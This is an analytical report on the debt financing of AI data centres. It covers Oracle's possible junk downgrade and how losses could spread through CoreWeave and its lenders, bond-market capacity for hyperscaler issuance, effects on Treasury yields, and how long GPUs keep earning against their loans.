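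A downgrade is more likely than a missed payment to set off wider losses. If S&P lowered Oracle's rating by one more notch, it would rate the company junk. The main bond indices combine ratings from several agencies, so S&P's decision alone might not remove Oracle from the investment-grade indices. But if a second agency also rated Oracle junk, funds that track those indices would have to sell its bonds, as would many insurers and pension funds.

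The buyers would mostly be funds that specialise in junk bonds. The US junk-bond market is worth about $1.5 trillion, so Oracle's $125 billion of debt would be a lot for it to absorb at once. If the yield on Oracle's debt had to rise by two percentage points to attract enough buyers, ten-year bonds would lose about 13% of their value. On $125 billion of such bonds, the loss would be about $16 billion, even if Oracle never missed a payment.

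A lender to another company might then charge more for either of two reasons. Oracle's trouble might be a sign that data centres earn less than lenders had thought, which would make CoreWeave's and SpaceX's bonds worth less too. Or the lender might have lost money on Oracle and have less to lend. A bond fund whose investors want their money back has to sell something, and it may sell Alphabet's bonds at a small loss rather than Oracle's at a large one. Such sales can spread losses from weak debt to strong debt.

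Higher borrowing costs do the most damage to companies that need new loans every year. Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use up more than $27 billion of cash. Without loans to cover that shortfall, it would have to cut its spending to around $19 billion. Nvidia would sell fewer chips and, as one of CoreWeave's biggest shareholders, would also lose money on its stake. Landlords that had borrowed to build data centres for CoreWeave would collect less rent to repay their own lenders.

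This chain of events is plausible, but trouble at several companies would most likely come from a shared customer. OpenAI buys computing from both Oracle and CoreWeave. If it cut its orders, both would lose revenue in the same month, which would hurt lenders to each company, even those with no connection to the other. An investor who owns both companies' bonds is less exposed to a delayed building in New Mexico, but is still exposed to trouble at OpenAI.

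Some links in Malek's chain have already had a mild test. By early December, borrowing costs had risen for Oracle and the neoclouds, but had barely risen for companies with large profits from other businesses. A default would be a harder test because it would force losses on lenders who could otherwise wait for prices to recover.

### Who would bear the losses

Life insurers and pension funds are natural buyers of the hyperscalers' long-dated bonds because they have to make payments decades from now. Bond funds also hold these bonds for savers. Banks arrange many of the loans to weaker borrowers and keep part of them. The investment firm Carlyle estimated that private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, could finance about $1 trillion of AI infrastructure.

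Carlyle also warned that aggressive lenders could end up with too much money in one industry, as some had with software companies. It advised investors to set concentration limits before construction speeds up further.

Little is known about how much each group holds. US insurers publish lists of their bonds, but a bond issued by a company that exists to own one data centre may be hard to recognise as AI debt. Private credit funds rarely disclose their loans, and even the Federal Reserve could not measure private AI debt exactly. Outsiders also cannot easily see who has sold the default swaps and would have to pay the buyers after a default.

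Banks may also have lent to AI borrowers indirectly. Suppose a private credit fund has $10 billion from investors, borrows another $5 billion from a bank and lends all $15 billion to neoclouds. The bank's records might describe the $5 billion as a loan to a fund, with no mention of AI. If the fund loses a fifth of what it lent, or $3 billion, its investors lose 30% of their money and the bank loses nothing. The bank would lose money only if the fund lost more than two-thirds of what it lent. But long before then the bank might refuse to renew its loan, and the fund would have to stop lending to neoclouds that were still healthy.

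Patterson compared this uncertainty with 2007, when the US economy was growing by 2% and unemployment was only 4.4%. The economy looked calm because the borrowing and the links between lenders were hard to see. She cited a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers thought AI spending by hyperscalers was the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

The comparison with 2007 has limits. Some investment banks then had borrowed about $30 for every dollar of their own, much of it in overnight loans, so a small loss could ruin them within days. A pension fund that owns Oracle's bonds can hold them through a fall in price, since its members cannot all demand their pensions at once. If most AI debt belongs to investors like that, losses would make people poorer without causing a financial crisis. If much of it belongs to funds that have borrowed from banks, the risk of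 a crisis is greater. It is unclear from the published figures which is the case.

### Why the losses might stay with the weakest

A data centre can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. Lenders can seize the chips, and a US court can let the company keep operating while it sells its sites and contracts. Meta and Microsoft already rent computing from CoreWeave and would want to keep it running. Demand was strong enough in August for another tenant to take over unwanted capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said rental prices for its newest chips were setting new highs and older ones were renting at prices last seen years earlier.

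Nvidia also has a strong reason to keep its customers in business. That month it announced plans to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. The money could replace funding from lenders who pull out, but it would also increase the exposure of Nvidia and some of the biggest private lenders to the same borrowers.

A takeover can keep a site running even though some of its lenders lose money. Suppose a neocloud owes $25 billion to lenders with first claim on its chips and $15 billion to other bondholders. If a stronger company buys everything for $30 billion, the first group gets all its money back and the second gets 33 cents on the dollar. If the price is $20 billion, the first group gets 80 cents on the dollar and the second gets nothing.

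The new owner would then have paid half of what the old owner had borrowed to build the data centres. It could rent them out more cheaply than other neoclouds and still make a profit, and they would have to cut their prices while still owing as much as before. A takeover could therefore protect suppliers and customers but make it harder for other weak borrowers to repay their debts.

Buyers might also be scarce when they are most needed. Meta could well want CoreWeave's chips if CoreWeave failed because a building was finished late or a loan was too expensive, but if it failed because demand for AI had fallen, Meta would probably have too many chips already. Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, so even in a good market they would have to pay for a large takeover with borrowed money, new shares or cash set aside for their own projects.

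Lenders have tried to limit their losses by lending against individual contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan*, explained that each of CoreWeave's large chip loans relies on particular customers' contracts, and that loan's lenders have first claim on the cash from them. In one loan, lenders advanced 90% against contracts reportedly with Microsoft, but only 75% against contracts reportedly with OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, lenders whose loans relied on Meta's contracts would still receive their money.

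The protection is weaker than the customers' names suggest, because a customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing. Meta's excellent credit doesn't help lenders if the data centre isn't ready. James Martin, senior US credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said investors were still comfortable financing projects further from completion but wanted more compensation. Some loans also outlast the contracts behind them. A $2.6 billion loan from August runs for about five years, while its customer contracts average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding someone to rent chips that are no longer new.

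### Downgrades, defaults and one large loan

Oracle's downgrade in July was the most serious formal setback for a large AI borrower in 2026. By early December, there were no reports that Oracle, CoreWeave or SpaceX had defaulted or had to abandon a bond sale. Nebius, another neocloud, cut its forecast for the year because of delays at its partners, but its revenue was still growing more than sixfold.

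CoreWeave was still able to borrow in the first week of December, when it raised a six-year loan of $4.35 billion to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, which it will use to serve Meta. 金融界 reported that investors placed orders for more than $10 billion and accepted an interest rate three percentage points above the benchmark. Bankers had expected the loan to yield between 7% and 7.5%, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. The loan had an investment-grade rating because Meta's contract and the chips backed it, and because CoreWeave would repay it gradually instead of all at the end.

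The sale supports the view that lenders can avoid a weak company and still fund its good projects. CoreWeave's other debt recovered too. The price of its default swaps fell by more than two percentage points that week, but was still more than double its June level. Its 2032 bonds rose to 79 cents on the dollar, from a low of about 72 the week before.

CoreWeave would need seven loans of $4.3 billion to raise the $27 billion or more that analysts expect it to use up in 2027. Customers may provide some of the money. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that Intrator expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. But if CoreWeave spends that money now, it won't have it to pay interest later, when it has to provide the computing those customers paid for. Each new secured loan also gives its lenders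 first claim on the chips and contracts it finances, so holders of CoreWeave's older unsecured bonds may recover less if the company fails.

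## Can the bond market absorb so much new debt?

Unlike CoreWeave's lenders, lenders to Amazon and Alphabet seldom worried about getting their money back, but by the summer of 2026 many of them wanted a higher yield before they would buy more bonds from the same few companies. Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at the fund manager Schroders, called this "indigestion" and said it was "not really a credit issue" for the strongest borrowers, in a Reuters report published by CTV News (2026).

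### How a safe borrower runs short of buyers

Most large investors limit how much they lend to any one company. Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Reuters that many pension and insurance investors stop at roughly 2% to 3% of their assets. An insurer with $50 billion and a limit of 2% can own $1 billion of Amazon's bonds. Once it has $900 million, it can buy only another $100 million, however safe it thinks Amazon is and whatever the yield. Amazon then has to sell to investors who own few of its bonds, some of whom skipped its earlier sales because the yield was too low.

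Across the whole market these limits still look distant. The five hyperscalers and SpaceX make up around 4.5% of the ICE BofA index of US corporate bonds, an average of 0.75% each, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). AI's share of new bonds is much larger. Chris Della Fave estimates it at 25%, compared with 4% two years earlier, The Straits Times reported. His figure is higher partly because it covers more borrowers, and partly because the index changes slowly, since it includes bonds sold many years ago.

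The market has much less room for long-dated bonds. Of the bonds the hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026, 41% had maturities beyond 15 years, compared with 16% of the index. For maturities above 26 years, the shares are 31.2% and 13.0%. If the six companies account for 4.5% of the whole index, they account for about 11% of its longest bonds (4.5% × 31.2 / 13.0), an average of nearly 2% each. Amazon, which has sold bonds due as late as 2076, is probably well above that average. A fund that buys only very long bonds may already be close to its limit for Amazon.

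Few investors want long-dated bonds, since their prices fall furthest when yields rise. Pension funds and life insurers can accept this risk because a rise in yields also reduces today's value of their future payments to members and policyholders. Traders call a bond's sensitivity to yields its *duration*, and often compare bonds by converting them into "ten-year equivalents". On that measure, $10 billion of thirty-year bonds carries as much interest-rate risk as almost $18 billion of ten-year bonds.

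When a borrower repays an old bond, the holders have cash to spend on a new one. Hyperscalers and chipmakers have only about $45 billion of bonds falling due in 2027 and 2028, compared with about $180 billion for banks, according to Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs whose analysis appears in 卜淑情's *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”* (2026) ("Goldman warns that the AI debt market is in the eye of the storm"). Investors therefore have to find new money for almost every AI bond. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) put AI-related debt at roughly 30% of net new investment-grade supply in dollars (new bonds minus repayments).

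Companies can get around the limits by borrowing in other currencies. Alphabet sold its 100-year bond in sterling and received £9.5 billion of orders for the £1 billion on offer. TwentyFour Asset Management thought Alphabet had chosen Britain because its pension funds and insurers are used to very long bonds. In November, Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. Early orders came to about US$5 billion, including some from the banks arranging the sales, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). These markets bring in new lenders, but the sales there were small beside the $67 billion of bonds that the five hyperscalers had sold in a single week shortly before.

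### Signs of strain during 2026

Order cover is the value of investors' orders for a new bond divided by the amount sold. Torsten Slok of Apollo calculated that cover for the hyperscalers' bonds fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, while cover for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reported Slok's figures and described a $25 billion bond sale by Amazon that July. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount Amazon was selling, down from 3.2 times in March.

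Amazon also had to offer a *new-issue concession* of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds, meaning that they yielded that much more than its comparable existing bonds. Analysts told Reuters that Amazon had paid a spread of roughly 120 basis points on its long-dated bonds, about twice what it would have paid a year earlier.

Order cover is an unreliable measure because investors ask for more than they want. A fund that wants $50 million of a bond will ask for $200 million if it expects to receive a quarter of its order, but only $100 million if it expects to receive half. So cover can halve even when investors want as many bonds as before. Slok's figure for July is also lower than the 2.5 for Amazon's sale, so he must have included weaker sales or counted orders differently. Even at 2.5 times, Amazon had orders for more than $60 billion.

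Other sales went better. TwentyFour Asset Management found that orders for thirty-year bonds were 4.5 times the amount sold for Oracle, 3.6 times for Meta and 4.6 times for a recent Alphabet sale, against an average of 2.98 times for all new US investment-grade bonds in 2026. It regarded Amazon's July sale as an exception that had surprised investors. Alphabet's concession of 10 to 15 basis points in August supports this. If investors had reached their limit for hyperscaler debt as a whole, Alphabet should have had to offer a larger concession than Amazon had a month before. But some investors may have reached their limit for Amazon's bonds and still had room for Alphabet's.

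By the autumn lenders were again asking for larger concessions, which averaged about 18 basis points on AI bonds in early November. The hyperscalers still found buyers for all $67 billion of debt they offered in the week beginning 29 October, so the strain made borrowing more expensive without limiting how much they could borrow.

In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Lotfi Karoui, a strategist at the bond manager Pimco, gave some evidence that the supply of bonds had raised spreads. By late May the hyperscalers had sold 13% of the year's new ten-year investment-grade bonds in dollars, but more than 30% of the thirty-year ones. The gap between their thirty-year and ten-year spreads had widened, unlike the gap for other nonfinancial companies. Lenders were thus asking for more extra yield at the maturity where the hyperscalers had sold a larger share of the new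 bonds. But an investor who trusts Meta for ten years and not for thirty would also want more extra yield on the longer bonds, so the pattern doesn't rule out doubts about AI.

A comparison of currencies supports the same conclusion. Advisor Perspectives (2026) measured the share of the market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index in two months. In the summer, that share of the dollar market reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025, but the euro market showed little sign of the same split. A general loss of faith in technology companies should have affected their euro bonds as well. However, the euro market contains fewer of those bonds, so they would affect the total less.

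AI borrowers added to the supply of bonds without driving other companies away. US corporate bond sales reached $1.9 trillion in the first eight months of 2026, up 29.8% from a year earlier, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). If a quarter of that was for AI, other borrowers sold about $1.43 trillion, nearly as much as the entire market in the same months of 2025. Matt Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, wrote at the end of November that the extra supply had not affected the broader market.

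An exception came in late October, when the Export-Import Bank of Korea postponed a yen bond sale because of volatile markets. 杨宸 linked the volatility only partly to AI borrowing plans.

### What 2027 could require

Forecasts of AI borrowing in 2027 run from $340 billion to $1.2 trillion. AFP attributed the highest forecast to Goldman Sachs, but probably mistook a forecast of spending for one of borrowing. In July, Goldman Sachs forecast that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would approach $1.2 trillion in 2027, with debt paying for about 35% of it, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). That comes to roughly $400 billion of bonds, up from an expected $250 billion in 2026.

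Another Goldman Sachs estimate, in 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药*, combines $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds with $300 billion of project finance, which lenders expect a particular project to repay from its own income. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson used the widest definition, all debt sold to build AI, and expected nearly $1 trillion. When he spoke in late October, Bloomberg had counted a little over $450 billion for AI so far in 2026, so the pace would have to roughly double.

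Papai's forecast of $340 billion is the narrowest. He left out data-centre bonds and complex loans for buying chips, and he thought those loans might exceed $100 billion. He assumed that the hyperscalers would spend about $930 billion, borrow 37.5% of it and raise 70% of that debt in dollars, which gives $244 billion. He expected chipmakers to sell another $50 billion to $75 billion. These assumptions add up to at most $319 billion, slightly less than his total, but he presented the forecast as a rough extrapolation and not as Goldman Sachs's official view.

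| Forecast for 2027 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Papai, in 卜淑情 | about $340bn | Ordinary bonds of hyperscalers and chipmakers |
| Goldman Sachs, in 中财网 | about $400bn | Investment-grade bonds of the five hyperscalers, in all currencies |
| Goldman Sachs, in 华尔街见闻 | $720bn | Hyperscaler bonds and project finance |
| Lloyd, in 杨宸 | nearly $1tn | All debt for building AI |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Straits Times | $1.2tn | Reported as borrowing, but probably capital expenditure |

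Lloyd thought the market should be able to absorb his $1 trillion because investors knew it was coming, but he expected turbulence. David Del Vecchio, who helps run US investment-grade bonds at PGIM, was less comfortable. He said the market was still taking in how large the borrowing might be, and investors had little reason to step in. Both could be right if investors wait for higher yields before buying. Brill was keeping cash aside to do that.

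In November Goldman Sachs forecast that sales of US investment-grade bonds would reach a record $2.4 trillion in 2027, or $1.15 trillion after repayments, according to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026). Papai's $340 billion would be 14% of total sales. Only about $22 billion a year of these companies' bonds will mature, so their borrowing after repayments would be about 28% of the market's $1.15 trillion. The second percentage better measures how much new money investors have to find. Even so, Goldman Sachs expected spreads across the market to widen only slightly. It expected AI debt to keep moving separately from other bonds and recommended holding a smaller share of technology debt than the index does.

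The limits on single borrowers would also matter more. Suppose the US corporate index contains $9 trillion of bonds, of which the hyperscalers and SpaceX owe 4.5%, or $405 billion. If they add $250 billion in 2027, after repayments, while the index grows by $1.15 trillion, their share rises to about 6.5%. If they keep choosing the same maturities, they would account for about 15% of the longest bonds, or an average of 2.5% each, in the middle of the range that Choi described. Her limits apply to all of an investor's assets, so a pension fund that also owns shares and Treasuries would have room to buy more, but a fund that owns only long-dated corporate bonds might not.

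Private lenders could provide some of the money. Goldman Sachs estimated that private funds had $4.5 trillion waiting to be invested, and was not worried about whether money would be available in 2027 and 2028. That sum covers private markets in general, including funds that buy whole companies, so much of it will never go into AI debt. Infrastructure funds, which invest in assets such as power lines and data centres, had $400 billion available in September 2025, according to Goldman Sachs.

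The market may have to absorb heavy borrowing for several years. Brill expected the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so their need to borrow could begin to fall in 2028. TwentyFour Asset Management doubted that the hyperscalers' spending would peak before then.

Demand for the new debt also depends heavily on yields staying high enough to attract investors who buy for yield. Brill noted that yields on investment-grade bonds were near the top fifth of their range over the past decade. A steep fall in Treasury yields would make borrowing cheaper for Alphabet, but some of those investors would be less willing to buy, and Alphabet might have to offer a wider spread to keep them.

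### Does AI debt make government borrowing more expensive?

Mark Malek told AFP that an investor who would otherwise buy a Treasury "might decide to buy Microsoft", and the US government then has to offer a higher yield. Economists call this *crowding out*. If it happens on a large scale, AI companies also raise their own borrowing costs, because the yields on their bonds rise with the government's.

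JPMorgan strategist Michael Cembalest estimated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt by early September, including debt of separate companies whose data-centre leases they back. The long-dated part was worth about $303 billion in ten-year equivalents, or 68% of the US government's new long-dated borrowing over the same period, according to *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

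Other economists estimated much smaller shares. In a February analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls expected AI companies to supply about an eighth as much duration as the Treasury in 2026. By June Ramaswamy had raised the estimate to roughly 15%, which he called "a huge number", according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, calculated a fifth, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

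| Estimate | AI debt | Government borrowing | AI debt as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cembalest, in Tiarsmith | $303bn in ten-year equivalents | New long-dated borrowing, about $446bn | 68% |
| AMRO, in Newsroom America | About $160bn of hyperscaler dollar bonds | 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries, $800bn | 20% |
| De Vere and colleagues | Up to $360bn in ten-year equivalents | All Treasuries, about $2.9tn in ten-year equivalents | 12.5% |

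Cembalest and the Dallas economists had similar figures for AI debt, but he compared that debt with less than a sixth as much government borrowing as they did. His figure for government borrowing covers only part of the year, and he seems to have left out Treasuries that replace maturing ones. Leaving them out makes sense because the holders of the maturing Treasuries have cash to reinvest. But the 68% ratio is easily misread to mean that AI companies were borrowing two-thirds as much as the US government. None of the three ratios measures how far yields moved.

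De Vere and colleagues described three ways AI borrowing can push up long-term yields. The most obvious is the sale of long-dated bonds.

Private loans can have the same effect. Their interest rates usually rise and fall with the market, but a data-centre owner wants a fixed cost. It therefore signs a *swap*, a contract to pay a bank a fixed rate for years and receive a floating rate in return. This puts the bank in a similar position to an investor who has bought a long-dated bond, so the market becomes less willing to hold other long-dated debt. Market participants suggested that such swaps might have been equivalent to $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

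The third way is through banks, which sell many bonds but prefer floating rates. They therefore use swaps in the opposite direction, which reduces the duration that other investors have to hold. If hyperscalers displaced banks in the bond market, this reduction would be smaller. The growth in total bond sales suggests hyperscalers had not displaced many other borrowers by August.

To judge the effect on yields, economists split the ten-year Treasury yield into the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the decade and the *term premium*, the extra return for tying up money for that long. An excess of long-dated bonds should raise the term premium. Karoui found that the ten-year yield rose by 51 basis points between 27 February, just before the war with Iran began, and late May. Higher expected short-term rates accounted for 38 basis points of the rise and the term premium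 for only 13. Government deficits and uncertainty about inflation also affect the term premium, so bond sales by AI companies probably explain less than 13 basis points.

AI may still have contributed to the other 38. Hundreds of billions of dollars of construction could make the economy run hotter, and investors would then expect the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher. But that would be an effect of the spending rather than the borrowing, and it would happen even if Amazon paid for every data centre in cash.

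AMRO's economists studied the days on which hyperscalers announced 14 bond sales between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two that fell on the same day as major economic data. The ten-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on those days than on others, and the term premium by about 2.5. Expected inflation barely changed, which makes it more likely that the bonds or the investment they fund raised the yield.

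The economists cited research by the Bank for International Settlements which suggests that the effect of a sale soon fades, and they warned that 14 sales is a small sample. They did not claim that the rises were permanent, in which case the 14 sales would have added more than half a percentage point to the government's borrowing costs. However, investors often expect a large sale before the company announces it, so some of the rise may come too early to be measured. A lasting rise of 0.1 percentage points would cost the government $800 million a year on the $800 billion of long-dated Treasuries it sold in the first nine months of 2026.

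The index provider MSCI expected AI borrowing to have a limited effect on Treasury yields. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (September 2026) argued that hyperscaler bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when their spreads are very low, because investors then regard the two as near substitutes. As spreads widen, the bonds become more like ordinary corporate debt. MSCI also expected higher costs to discourage the companies from borrowing. Banks might be unable to do much more business with them, because banks limit their exposure to each borrower and the default swaps they buy to stay within those limits had become expensive.

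The argument about costs has not held up well. TwentyFour Asset Management observed that the hyperscalers had absorbed a large rise in their funding costs "and changed nothing", and they borrowed $67 billion in one week two months after MSCI's article. The argument about substitutes is better, but it applies to only some investors. MSCI acknowledged that AI debt may have an especially strong effect on the many funds that follow an index containing both Treasuries and corporate bonds.

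Holdings data give some support to both sides. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* reports that investors' holdings of long-dated Treasuries fell from late June and that some investors moved modestly towards corporate bonds. But hyperscaler spreads widened while Treasury yields rose, so investors were asking for more yield on all long-dated debt. If they had simply preferred hyperscaler bonds to Treasuries, those spreads should have narrowed.

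The US government's borrowing remained a much larger influence on long-term yields than AI debt. The government owed more than $40 trillion, and its deficit was well above 6% of GDP. Japanese investors, who used to buy long-dated Treasuries almost regardless of price, could now earn attractive yields at home. TwentyFour Asset Management concluded that AI debt was adding to the pressure on long-term yields but was not its source. In August the bank Julius Baer found that Treasury auctions were still attracting enough buyers, according to Pound Sterling Live.

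October provided a rough test of how much the amount of AI debt affects yields. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from above 5.3% early in the month to 4.94% by the 29th, although AI companies had paid back very little and Meta had just disclosed that it might raise hundreds of billions of dollars more. The fall was almost three times as large as the entire rise in the term premium that Karoui had measured in the spring. Something other than the amount of AI debt must have moved yields most that month.

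Demand for safe assets fits the timing of the fall in yields better than inflation does. AFP had blamed the war with Iran and high energy prices for much of the earlier rise, but oil prices were going up again in late October, which should have pushed yields higher. France was also in political turmoil, Alphabet's shares had their worst day on record on the 29th, and Ed Yardeni had already noticed investors moving from AI bonds into Treasuries. Fear about AI debt can therefore lower the US government's borrowing costs, at least for a while. Hedge funds may have made the swings larger in both directions, since they held 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025 and trade much faster than pension funds.

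AI debt may still be pushing Treasury yields up despite the fall. Without that debt, the yield might have dropped further, to 4.8%. The record week of hyperscaler bond sales also began only on 29 October, after most of the fall, so the market had not yet had to absorb those bonds. The fall is harder to reconcile with Della Fave's prediction to AFP at the start of October that AI debt would keep yields from falling dramatically even if the war and the oil market calmed down. Within a month, yields had fallen by more than a third of a percentage point while oil was still getting more expensive.

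## Will AI earn enough before the equipment wears out?

Data-centre companies can borrow more cheaply when Treasury yields fall, as they did in October 2026. But whether they can repay loans for chips depends more on how soon the chips start earning money, and how many years they keep earning it, than on the interest rate.

### The yearly payment on $1 billion of equipment

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to buy chips and servers, and repays the loan in equal yearly payments over the equipment's useful life. For a loan P at interest rate r over n years, each payment A is

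A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

| Interest rate | Useful life | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | $231m |
| 7% | 5 years | $244m |
| 15% | 5 years | $298m |
| 7% | 3 years | $381m |
| 7% | 8 years | $167m |

On a $1 billion loan repaid over five years, cutting the interest rate from 7% to 5% saves the company $13 million a year. If the equipment stays in use for eight years and the loan is repaid over that time, the company saves almost six times as much, even at 7%. Its yearly payments are then lower than the $200 million it would owe on an interest-free five-year loan. A company that borrows for five years at 15%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October, needs less each year than one that borrows at 7% for chips that last only three years.

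For a building, the payment over thirty years is $81 million at 7% and $65 million at 5%, and a few extra years of use change it little. Interest rates therefore matter considerably to the owner of a data-centre building, but less to the tenant who fills it with chips.

The company also needs its revenue to arrive early enough to make each payment. If the equipment earns $1.3 billion after running costs, spread evenly over five years, it brings in $260 million a year, which covers each annual payment of $244 million. If the same total arrives as $100 million in the first year and $300 million in each of the next four, the company is $144 million short when the first payment falls due and needs other money to survive until the second year.

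Delays do more damage, because chips lose value while they sit in storage until a building is ready. Suppose chips that could earn money for five years spend the first year in storage. A year's interest raises the debt to $1.07 billion, and the company has four years left to repay it. That takes $316 million a year instead of $244 million.

### How long AI chips keep earning

An AI chip's life ends when it breaks, or earlier, when customers will no longer pay enough for its output to justify running it. Few chips seem to run until they break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) put the physical life of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, at seven to nine years. The companies' accounts assume about six years, and pessimists say three. Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud business both retired models that still worked. Google shut down its last P100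 chips in September 2026, nine years after that model's launch, and Microsoft had retired the V100 after eight years.

A much-quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from misreading stoppages as broken chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory stopped training 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every hundred chips. But Zeoli pointed out that most such faults need only a restart. At the Delta research cluster in the US, operators replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip each year and 0.82% of a newer type. The newer chip's rate is based on only two broken chips, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, though it is unlikely to be as high as 9%.

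The retirement dates are weaker evidence. A cloud company may keep a few old chips running for customers who have not moved their software, long after most chips of that model have stopped earning much. Companies also bought far fewer P100s and V100s than they do today's chips. If millions of chips turn six at the same time, their owners will need many more customers willing to use old equipment.

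CoreWeave has already rented out A100 chips, a model from 2020, on contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. These contracts are better evidence than a retirement date because a customer has agreed to pay. But a nine-year-old chip can earn more than its electricity costs and still contribute little towards a loan. The useful life in the payment example includes only the time when the equipment earns the full payment, which will be shorter than the time when it earns anything.

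CoreWeave's lenders have taken a middle position. Their loan agreements write the chips down to zero in equal steps over six years, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The agreements also forbid CoreWeave to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business, so the chips' value after the first customer leaves depends on the rent from the next one. CoreWeave will accept any rent that is better than leaving the equipment switched off, and the customer will pay no more than it would cost to produce the same computing itself. The range between those limits could be wide, and the first large renewals will show where the rent falls within it. However, a renewal by a customer with years of work already on CoreWeave's machines may be a poor guide to what a new customer would pay.

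The hyperscalers also disagree about how long servers will last. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its own to five and a half.

Zeoli thought that a chip earns most of its money early while the accounts spread its cost evenly, and that both sides were therefore arguing about the wrong thing. A company that writes off $1.2 billion of chips over six years records a cost of $200 million a year. If the chips earn $450 million in the first year and $100 million in the last, the company reports a profit of $250 million at the start and a loss of $100 million at the end. A hyperscaler that doubles its spending every year owns mostly new chips, so its profits look better than they will once the average chip is older. That later fall in profits should worry shareholders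 more than lenders, provided that the loan shrinks as quickly as the earnings do. Because chips earn the most at the start, a construction delay can also deprive the owner of their best year.

Cheap open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, could extend the life of old chips because they do not always need the newest equipment. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September by Ornn, a company that sells data on chip rental prices, compared eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. This could help owners who rent out old chips but hurt lenders to the newest data centres, because many of those centres depend on orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models.

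### Griffin, Gray and the figures on demand

On 20 October Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. His reason was that American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI models, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). He also said that many were reconsidering what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI, according to 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026) ("Three Wall Street heavyweights debate the AI bubble"). He still saw value in the technology and expected a "golden era for entrepreneurs". He regretted having sold his Amazon shares in the dot-com era, when many companies failed and a few went on to lead their industries for decades. His opinion had changed considerably since January, when he called AI garbage.

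Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, replied two days later that demand was almost parabolic. He said that companies in the telecom bubble of the 1990s built capacity and hoped customers would come, whereas AI companies were hoping to keep up with the customers they already had. However, when Gray described a business that could not keep up with customers, he was talking about Ode, a consulting business that Blackstone had set up with Anthropic, according to 钛媒体's *黑石总裁反驳人工智能泡沫论* (2026) ("Blackstone's president rejects talk of an AI bubble"). Demand for advice on using AI shows interest in it, but the clients don't yet know whether using it will be profitable.

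Gray said on 3 November that companies Blackstone had invested in were spending 20 times as much on AI models as a year earlier, and that they did so because it brought real financial benefits, 金融界 reported. But spending can easily grow that much from a small base. A company that went from $50,000 to $1 million would still be spending too little for its board to notice.

Blackstone also has a large stake in the answer, with data centres worth $200 billion. Nearly all of its AI infrastructure investments involve hyperscalers on leases of 15 years or more. Gray's confidence in his own investments is therefore reasonable even if Griffin is right, because Microsoft would keep paying rent through an AI slump. Gray conceded that neoclouds were having trouble raising money, but he thought their business was good and that they would get the funding, 凤凰网 reported.

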